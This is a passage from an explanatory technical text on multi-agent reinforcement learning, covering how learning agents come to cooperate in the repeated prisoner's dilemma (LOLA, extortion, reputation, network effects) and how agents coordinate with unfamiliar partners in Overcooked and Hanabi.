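### When cooperation pays

Suppose B cooperates until A defects once and then defects for ever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 from the earlier table, A can earn 3 in every round, or 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

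cooperating: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

defecting: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both returns by 1 − γ gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − 4γ for defecting, so cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting once the discount factor γ reaches 1/2. The original returns are both 6 at γ = 1/2, and at γ = 0.9 they are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) compares three replies to it: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between the two. Alternating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperating beats this only if γ is above 2/3, so the milder punishment works only on a more patient opponent.

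The argument also assumes that the end of the game is uncertain or very far away. If the players know which round is last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Why independent learners still defect

If both players always defect, neither can do better by changing only its own policy, so this pair of policies remains an equilibrium. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, and the calculation above does not determine which one a pair of learners will reach.

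Independent learners usually end up in mutual defection because of how training begins. At first, B cooperates with some probability p, whatever A did in the last round. A earns 3p on average by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) by defecting, so defecting earns 1 + p more. Defecting also doesn't reduce A's later rewards, because B has not yet learned to punish it. B is in the same position, so both learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. From then on, A earns one point less in each round it cooperates. The robots that gave up on the large apple made the same kind of mistake.

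In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran the training 50 times with a discount factor of 0.96, far above the minimum needed to sustain cooperation. The payoffs were −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. The learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for permanent mutual defection.

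### LOLA: anticipating the opponent's next update

An independent learner changes its policy in ways that would raise its return if the opponent stayed the same. Foerster and colleagues proposed a method, known as LOLA after the title of their paper, in which the agent instead makes changes that would raise its return after the opponent has learned from them.

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two policies and V₁ and V₂ for the two expected returns. An independent learner with step size δ changes θ₁ by δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁. LOLA instead maximises

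V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

is the step that an independent learner with step size η would take in the opponent's place. If that step is small, the expression is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Differentiating this with respect to θ₁, while treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as fixed, gives the LOLA update:

change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is ordinary independent learning, and the second is opponent shaping. To see the second term's effect, let θ₂ be B's tendency to cooperate and θ₁ be how strictly A copies B's last move. A gains when B cooperates more, so ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is positive. The more strictly A reciprocates, the more B gains from cooperating, so the other factor is positive too. Their product pushes A towards reciprocity, whereas independent learning gives A little incentive to reciprocate.

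In the experiments, a policy consisted of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for independent learners, and earned −1.06 per round. A separate comparison paired different kinds of learners:

| Players | Return per round |
|---|---|
| Two independent learners | −1.99 each |
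| LOLA against an independent learner | −1.28 for LOLA, −1.54 for the other |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 each |

An independent learner earns more against LOLA than against another independent learner, but less than its LOLA opponent does. Each player does better by switching to LOLA, whichever method the other uses. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that expects its opponent to use LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it earned −1.17, no better than ordinary LOLA, so in this game players had no incentive to adopt more elaborate forms of anticipation. They did not test opponents that search for weaknesses by means other than small gradient steps.

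LOLA needs second derivatives, the opponent's return and the opponent's parameters, which no real competitor would reveal. When the researchers estimated the derivatives from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, the share of tit-for-tat fell to 66.4%. They also tried the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent each earn 1 for any coin they take, but the red agent loses 2 whenever the blue agent takes a red coin, and vice versa. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while independent learners took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour, the figure dropped to about 60%.

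When two LOLA agents play each other, each also wrongly treats the other as an independent learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. An obvious remedy is to build an agent that expects a LOLA opponent, another that expects that agent, and so on, but this sequence does not always converge. In one simple game with a large look-ahead step, the measured inconsistency between the two agents' expectations rose from 128 for LOLA to 131,072 for the sixth-order version.

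Willi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to produce a pair of updates that are each correct given the other. This worked over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. LOLA can also push agents away from stable solutions of the game, which researchers had blamed on its inconsistent updates, but the consistent updates did not fix this. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the consistent agents earned a nearly optimal total without finding tit-for-tat. Reciprocity therefore does not come from modeling the opponent correctly, and LOLA's mistaken model may even help produce it. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, which mixes LOLA with a more stable update to guarantee convergence, and Piche and colleagues have applied a later method, Advantage Alignment, to language models.

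### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA's advantage over an independent learner is a mild case of what game theorists call extortion. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed, unequal split of the gains from cooperation. Suppose A cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after B exploited it, 7/26 after it exploited B, and 0 after both defected. If B always defects, both end up defecting every round and earn 1 each. If B always cooperates, B averages about 1.9 and A about 3.7. B does better the more it cooperates, but A's gain over mutual defection is always three times B's.

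An opponent that adapts to its own reward will therefore give in. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that agents trained to take the other's learning into account learned to extort independent learners, even when they started from pure defection. When two of these agents faced each other, they moved from extortion to cooperation. The example above suggests a reason, since two players with A's strategy soon get stuck at 1 each, and either can escape only by cooperating more often.

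In a mixed group, games against independent learners move an agent from mutual defection towards extortion, and games against other learning-aware agents move it from extortion towards cooperation. The method avoids LOLA's second derivatives, but it still requires someone to divide the population into fast learners and slower agents that observe them.

### Adapting within a single game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). They used policies with a memory of the whole game so far. Such a policy can change its behaviour from round to round while its parameters stay fixed, because its input keeps growing. This is called in-context learning. One agent can then fill both roles, adapting quickly within a game and slowly across games as training changes its parameters.

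The agents played games of 100 rounds with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for being exploited, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy described by the same five probabilities as in the LOLA experiments, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced and had to work it out from the moves.

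Each policy was a small recurrent network with 128 hidden units. The researchers trained it either by independent learning with a standard actor-critic method or by Predictive Policy Improvement, which trains the network to predict the next observation, action and reward. To choose a move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, then makes the move that earns more reward more likely. It then retrains on the resulting games. Neither method gives an agent access to its opponent's parameters or rewards beyond what it can see in play.

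Averaged over ten random seeds, learners trained with either method came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then made two changes separately. In one, they told each agent which opponent it faced, by giving it the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. In the other, they removed the random strategies, so that learners met only each other. Each change led to mutual defection.

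The researchers explain the cooperation as a chain of steps and tested most of the links separately:

1. They trained an agent only against the random strategies. Within a single game, it identified its opponent and moved to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned to extort it, exploiting its readiness to adapt. With the actor-critic method, the newcomer earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation would bring. With the predictive method it earned about 0.9, still more than its victim.
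3. They let two extorting agents train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and the parameter updates then reinforced the change.

In the full mixture, the random opponents keep every agent adaptable, so the other learners can still extort it. Early in training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more, as the explanation predicts. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate.

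The two changes are good evidence that the agents need both varied opponents and uncertainty about them. They are weaker evidence that extortion is the cause, because an agent that trains against random strategies also meets some that resemble tit-for-tat and may learn to reciprocate directly. For the predictive method, removing the random strategies also meant replacing the pretraining data, so that comparison changed two things at once. The third step was also less reliable with the actor-critic method. Over five seeds, the agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later fell back into defection.

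### Does the result scale?

Weis and colleagues conclude that their approach offers "a scalable path to learning cooperative behaviors". They reason that large pretrained models already adapt in context and train on varied data, so ordinary reinforcement learning against varied opponents might be enough. The method removes LOLA's worst obstacles to scaling because it needs neither second derivatives nor access to the opponent's parameters, but it was tested only with two players who had two actions each. VentureBeat described the experiment as training "an LLM agent" and presented the approach as a blueprint for companies, although the paper contains no language model.

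Several features of the repeated prisoner's dilemma may not carry over to more complex settings. Five random numbers are enough to sample any strategy that looks one round back, but nobody knows how to sample evenly from all the ways of behaving in Cleanup, let alone in a negotiation. Cooperation in these settings also takes long sequences of actions, and LOLA's results were worse in a game where agents had to walk to the right coin to cooperate.

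The fixed length of the game is a subtler problem. The researchers chose 100 rounds because that is long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable model could count the rounds, see that defecting is best in the last one, and reason backwards to defecting in all of them. Ending each game at a random round would fix this, but the result with a fixed length depends partly on the agents' limitations.

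Informing the agents about their opponents destroyed cooperation. This result may matter most outside the laboratory, because companies that deploy agents will often know whose agent is on the other side, and a sufficiently capable agent may be able to work it out. Baker's experiments with uncertain social preferences similarly depended on limited information, since reciprocity was useful only when agents could not be sure who was on their side.

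### How much the future must count

Independent learners do not always need such devices. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated when a cooperative strategy is stable for these learners, meaning that small disturbances in what the agents have learned die out. Their test is whether the action the strategy prescribes is strictly the best after every possible outcome. They applied it to the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b.

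Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if γ > c/b, but one exploratory defection ends cooperation for good, and the strategy becomes unstable when γ is high and exploration is rare. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. It needs the stricter condition γ > c/(b − c), but after a slip, two players using it return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

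Tit-for-tat fails the test because two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other after an accidental defection, and a player who values future rewards does better by forgiving. That player then drifts towards cooperating unconditionally, which lets its opponent exploit it. This does not contradict the LOLA result, because two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes have no reason to change, and the LOLA update also rewards an agent for keeping its opponent cooperative.

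The thresholds depend heavily on the payoffs. With b = 5 and c = 1, grim trigger needs γ above 0.2 and win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above 0.25. Weis and colleagues used a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where grim trigger needs γ above 0.5 and win-stay, lose-shift would need γ above 1, which is impossible. Win-stay, lose-shift also fails with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, because a defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in the next round, so any discounting makes defection worthwhile.

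Learners may not reach a stable cooperative strategy, since always defecting is stable too. Geng and colleagues saw simulated Q-learners leave mutual defection and settle on win-stay, lose-shift. They attribute the escape to chance variation in the games an agent learns from, which shrinks with the square root of the number of games per update. In a related game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, escapes became exponentially rarer as this number grew. This may be why Foerster and colleagues' independent learners kept defecting. Some used exact gradients, which have no chance variation, and others used 4,000 sampled games per update. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

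Retaliation becomes less precise in larger groups, where punishing one defector also hurts the others. Geng and colleagues studied groups of k players who pay into a shared pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally. If defections can tip the environment from a good state, with multiplier r(A), into a degraded one, with multiplier r(B), unconditional cooperation is stable only if

k < r(A) + γ · (r(A) − r(B))

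With multipliers of 3 and 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4.35, so at most four players can sustain cooperation. Greater patience raises the limit only modestly.

### Learned reputation

In a large population, two agents may rarely meet twice, so an agent can seldom retaliate against a partner that defected. Reputation lets other agents retaliate instead. Geng and colleagues find that if agents cooperate only with partners in good standing, and can see a partner's standing with probability q, cooperation is stable when γ·q > c/b. More patience (higher γ) can partly make up for less information about others (lower q), and vice versa. The calculation assumes that the rule for turning behaviour into reputation is given in advance.

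Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn the reputation rule as well. Ten agents play in random pairs. Each keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and adjusts it after hearing its neighbours' scores and again after playing. At the start all scores are 0, and a high score has no fixed meaning. The agents learn how to update the scores and how to act on them from the game's rewards and a training term that pulls each agent's scores towards its neighbours' average. The designers chose that term, so the claim that reputation emerges entirely from the game's rewards is a little too strong.

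In the donation game, these agents cooperated at high rates, while PPO agents without reputation defected. In a grid-world Coin Game, the improvement was only moderate. Removing the gossip step reduced cooperation considerably, and removing the update from direct experience eliminated it, because the gossip was then no longer tied to what agents had done. The results are averages over six runs.

The learned norms looked different from familiar ones. When every agent was connected to every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and cooperate with those they had defected against. This looks more like taking turns than rewarding good behaviour. When Song and colleagues placed one trained agent among several kinds of hand-written strategies, it cooperated with those that responded to its reputation and slightly less with those that always cooperated,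 having learned how much it could exploit others without harming its reputation too much.

Rewarding reputation can backfire. One comparison method multiplies each payoff by 0.5 + 0.5 × the agent's reputation, so a better reputation brings larger rewards but also larger losses. An agent with a perfect reputation takes the full loss from cooperating with a defector, while one with a neutral reputation takes only half, so the most respected agents have the strongest incentive to stop cooperating with defectors.

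### Who meets whom

Son and colleagues trained 32 independent deep Q-learners that could play only against their neighbours in a network. They used three types of network and randomly generated 100 of each. Each agent saw only its current opponent's last move. In networks where each possible link existed with a probability above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Agents maintained more cooperation in sparser networks and in those with longer paths between agents.

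They offer two explanations. The first is that an agent with many neighbours rarely faces the same strategy twice in a row, which acts much like a lower discount factor. With their payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player stops being worthwhile when γ falls to 0.2, which is also the value of c/b in Geng and colleagues' formula. This cannot explain why networks also became less cooperative as paths got shorter when the researchers rewired links without changing their number. For these networks, Son and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that defection reaches distant agents faster when paths are shorter. Song and colleagues' results fit the pattern, since their agents cooperated most in networks with a few highly connected hubs and least when all agents were connected to each other.

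In a second experiment, each of the 32 agents could choose any other as a partner. This favoured cooperation, because agents sought out partners who had cooperated before. When agents saw an opponent's identity number and only one past move, however, the share of mutually cooperative games fell below 0.3. A defector then had to learn only which victim to exploit, while a cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. With five or ten past moves, the share rose above 0.5 and was no longer clearly different from the share without identities.

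Identity had a similar effect in Weis and colleagues' experiment, but Song and colleagues' agents keep a separate score for every individual and still cooperate. Gossip may explain the difference, because it lets an agent learn about a defector without having been its victim.

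## Overcooked and Hanabi: cooperating with partners not met in training

In the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, all players receive the same reward, so an agent does not have to find out whether its partner will cooperate, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet agents that score very well with their training partners often fail with anyone else. They are trained to maximize their score with those partners, while the designers usually want an agent that can work with people or with agents from another developer.

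### How arbitrary conventions form

Suppose two agents, A and B, each pull one of two levers without seeing the other's choice. Both earn 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. If B pulls the left lever with probability q, A earns q on average by pulling left and 1 − q by pulling right. Early in training, q is slightly above or below 0.5 by chance. At q = 0.52, A learns to pull left a little more often, which gives B more reason to pull left too, and soon both always pull left and earn 1. In another run that starts at q = 0.48, both end up always pulling right and also earn 1.

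Each pair has formed a convention, a choice that works only because both partners make it. If we pair agents from different runs, they match half of the time, so the average score is 0.5 in cross-play and 1 in self-play. The problem doesn't show in the training scores, because every run reached the maximum.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a larger version with ten levers, nine of which give a reward of 1 and one a reward of 0.9. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do much better if both pulled the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Agents trained in self-play learned to score 1 with their own partners but failed almost completely with agents from other runs.

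Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. Agents trained separately must cooperate without practicing together first. Their developers may agree in advance on a learning method, but not on a strategy for the game. The partners share a goal, unlike in the Melting Pot test suite, which includes unfamiliar partners whose interests conflict.

### Overcooked with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study the problem with human partners. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns both cooks 20 points. The researchers added small shaped rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup is cooking,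 and lifting the soup out. They reduced these rewards to zero during training, unlike in Dota 2, so by the end the cooks earned points only for soups served.

The researchers designed five kitchens:

- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a shorter way to some of the stations than the other.
- In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a circular corridor and block each other unless both go the same way round.
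- In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, so one must hand ingredients and dishes to the other.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Self-play had already produced strong players of Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this success does not carry over to cooperation. When rewards are opposed, an agent plans for its opponent's best reply, so the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In their example, the agent picks a move that guarantees 3 and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. When the reward is shared, an agent that expects a perfect partner picks the move that could bring 8, and gets 1 when the human does something else. Mixed teams of people and agents had also done well in both games, but the agents may have been strong enough individually to make up for poor coordination.

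The researchers compared two ways of training a cook. Some agents trained only with other agents, either in self-play or in a population of three. Others trained with a model that had learned to imitate human players from recordings of about 16 games per kitchen between pairs of people. In most kitchens, these agents had to start in self-play and switch to the human model gradually. Otherwise they left the cooking to the model and never learned to do it, much like the lazy agents that appear with team rewards.

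In the user study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as high as the better of those types in the other two. The difference over all kitchens was statistically significant. But the researchers had excluded 41 games, mostly because participants were idle or got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With these games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

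Carroll and colleagues also describe how the self-play agents failed. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, so it waited for that pot's soup while the human filled the other. In Coordination Ring, agents usually acted as if their partner would circle in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. People learned to step aside, which probably made the self-play agents look better in the user study than in simulation.

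### Training with a population of partners

Recording people is expensive, and in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided it with a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play, differing only in their random starting weights, and saved three copies of each: one untrained, one that earned about half its final reward, and one fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 copies as partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

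The pool thus varied in both conventions and skill. The researchers tested how much each kind of variety mattered by counting soups per game with a network that imitates people:

| Training partners | Soups per game |
|---|---|
| 32 agents, fully trained copies only | 4.7 |
| 4 agents, three copies each | 8.4 |
| 32 agents, three copies each | 10.6 |
| 128 agents, three copies each | 10.8 |

Training with 12 partners of mixed skill worked much better than training with 32 skilled ones. When paired with an untrained partner, an agent trained only with skilled partners delivered 1.0 soups, while one trained with partners at all three skill levels delivered 8.6. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice with partners who are slow or stand still, and less from practice with partners who follow different conventions.

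In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and earned 10 cents per soup. Teams that included the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained in self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. Participants also preferred the new agent to each of the others, although its advantage over the agent trained with the human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

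The recorded games suggest why. People rarely moved, and agents trained in self-play had hardly ever seen a partner stay still so much. The agents trained with the varied pool moved more than the others in four of the five kitchens, presumably because they got stuck behind people less often. They also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

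All the partners in the pool were trained to maximise the same reward, so adding more of them does not prepare an agent for people with other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onions are close and tomatoes are far away, so every self-play agent learns to make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions collects tomatoes instead, the agent, which has never met such a partner, spoils the soup, even though it is acting correctly according to its reward. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method could produce poor partners if the reward did not match how people approach the task.

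### Hidden cards in Hanabi

In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, but in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and five ranks, and the team builds one stack per colour in rank order, for a maximum score of 25. A player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

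Because hints are scarce, agents learn to make them convey more information than the rules provide. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent hinting "blue" to tell its partner to play the leftmost card, which only a partner from the same training run would understand. Hu and colleagues found a case where one agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

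Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents in self-play with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest method for Hanabi, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. These agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with each other.

### Other-Play

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to make arbitrary conventions useless during training. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states and actions that changes nothing about the rules or the rewards, like swapping the names of two levers that pay the same. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the highest value of

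average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. Take the two levers from above, add a third that pays 0.9, and let the symmetries be "no change" and "swap left and right". If both agents always pull left, they get 1 without the swap and 0 with it, or 0.5 on average. If both always pull the third lever, they get 0.9 either way, so Other-Play settles on the third lever. Without the third lever, every policy averages 0.5 and Other-Play has nothing better to offer.

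In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. In each training game, every agent sees its own random recolouring of the cards. Agents can't learn a convention such as "blue" meaning "play the leftmost card", because one agent's blue may be its partner's red. A colour hint still correctly identifies which of the partner's cards share a colour.

The researchers combined Other-Play with SAD and with a version of SAD that has an additional training task, predicting which of the agent's own cards are playable or safe to discard:

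| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods have nearly the same self-play scores, so those scores would not help anyone choose between them. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it makes agents rely on the literal content of hints. Neither removes every private convention. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Recolouring does not disrupt this convention because it treats all colours alike.

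Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent scored 15.75 on average and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 and 85% for teams with the self-play agent. The Other-Play teams scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

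The study is small, but it also shows a limit of cross-play as a test. The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but did badly with people. Agents with the same network design and training method may share habits that no human has. A high cross-play score therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will cooperate well with people, though a low one is a strong warning.

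Other-Play also needs someone to specify the symmetries, and computing them for an arbitrary game is hard. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoid this by training a sequence of agents. The first plays at random, and each later agent learns the best response to the one before it. The first Other-Play study had tried this without success, but it worked well in Hanabi when Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns the symmetries, including relabellings that preserve the expected score without exactly preserving the rules. Agents trained with 11 of these averaged 23.59 points with relabelled copies of their own partner. Training maximises this score, however, so it isn't comparable to the cross-play scores in the table.

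### Conflicting conventions or unfamiliar states?

Carroll and colleagues had considered whether training with a human model helped only because human play is more varied than a trained agent's, so the agent encountered more situations. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) later argued in *OvercookedV2* that encountering too few situations in training explains most of the failures in the original kitchens.

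A guessing game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which controls two light bulbs. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and names the animal, so he and Alice don't need to agree on a button in advance. But agents trained in self-play failed in cross-play, because each Alice had settled on certain buttons and her Bob had never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

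Gessler and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Overcooked. When a person left plates on several counters, the published agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could perform every step needed to make another soup.

To test the explanation, they trained ten agents per kitchen in ordinary self-play and ten in self-play with varied starting positions. At intervals, they let the agents in the second group play with each other, saved every tenth state from these games, and started later training episodes from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with itself. These were the average scores:

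| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had no gap to explain, and in Forced Coordination the varied starts closed nearly all of the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Their conclusion is too strong for Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction and the gap only shrank from 118 to 71. The saved states may even have taught the agents something about each other's conventions, since an agent that starts in the middle of a game between two others starts in a situation that their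 habits created.

A human study of the same kitchen also suggests that conventions matter there. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with a set of partners chosen because their conventions were incompatible. When the agent played with people, it scored above the average for playing with an expert human. In situations where the conventions called for different moves, the convention found by self-play matched what people did only about half the time, so the agent needed to know the others too.

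### What OvercookedV2 tests

The new version gives the cooks something to communicate about. Each cook sees only the squares near it, there are several ingredients and recipes, and a sign shows which recipe to cook. In many layouts, only one of the cooks can see the sign. Three types of layout test different ways of passing on the information:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, for a small cost. Agents trained in self-play avoid the cost by inventing a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter.
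- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code during the game.
- In Demo Cook, the cooks get neither a button nor feedback, and a cook can show the recipe only by starting to prepare it.

The table gives the average self-play score and then the average cross-play score for the simpler layout of each type. Scores can be negative because players lose points for wrong deliveries.

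| Training method | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

With varied starts, a large gap now remains in the first two columns, as the designers intended. Varied starts still help a lot in Demo Cook, so unfamiliar states remain part of the problem there. Fictitious Co-Play has the smallest gaps, but mainly because its agents also do badly in self-play. Their small pool of partners may explain this. A fixed policy cannot solve the Test-Time Protocol layouts, since the right code depends on the partner. An agent has to learn the code during the game, like the agents that adapted in context to their opponents in the prisoner's dilemma.

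*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the original kitchens offer only onions and one recipe, so a cook has to guess where its partner will go but never what it wants to make. The paper uses a version of Counter Circuit with tomatoes and three recipes. Cooks on opposite sides of the ring can't see each other, so each must infer the recipe from what is in the pot and which ingredients its partner fetches.

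### Unseen kitchens and human partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues later found that a single self-play agent trained this way worked better with people it had never met. Their attempts to vary the partners as well worked poorly with standard networks.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a population of self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens, save copies at different skill levels, and then train a new agent with these copies as partners in varied kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. When the researchers removed this prediction task, cross-play scores dropped clearly.

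They first tested the method on a simple game in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved. A self-play agent trained with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent. Varied environments had therefore not prevented conventions from forming, and unfamiliar states alone can't easily explain the failure in this game.

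The researchers kept the five original Overcooked kitchens out of training, but their agent achieved a higher average cross-play score there than methods trained separately in each one. It also did best in 100 other unseen kitchens, where methods trained in a single kitchen failed.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with six kinds of agent in random order. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other, including the varied-kitchen self-play agent and Fictitious Co-Play. Participants also rated the new agent more adaptable and less frustrating. This is the best evidence so far that agents can cooperate with strangers in places they have not seen, but the new kitchens differ only in floor plan. The actions, rules and rewards stay the same, and in the two kitchens people played, every soup follows the same recipe.

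Scores also don't capture everything that makes a good partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with a varied set of deliberately imperfect partners. When paired with people in the five original kitchens, these agents had fewer collisions per soup delivered than agents trained with the comparison methods, and they coordinated more smoothly. But all the methods generally scored lower with people than with other agents, partly because some participants had little experience of the game.

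### Language models as partners

Language models can play a new game without training for it, since they can read the rules. They may also share much common knowledge, which could help them pick the same convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine small games, including one that Hu and colleagues had devised. In that game, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can quit for a shared reward of 1, turn a light on or leave it off with no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Bob can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 if he's right and loses them 10 if he's wrong, or quit for 0.5.

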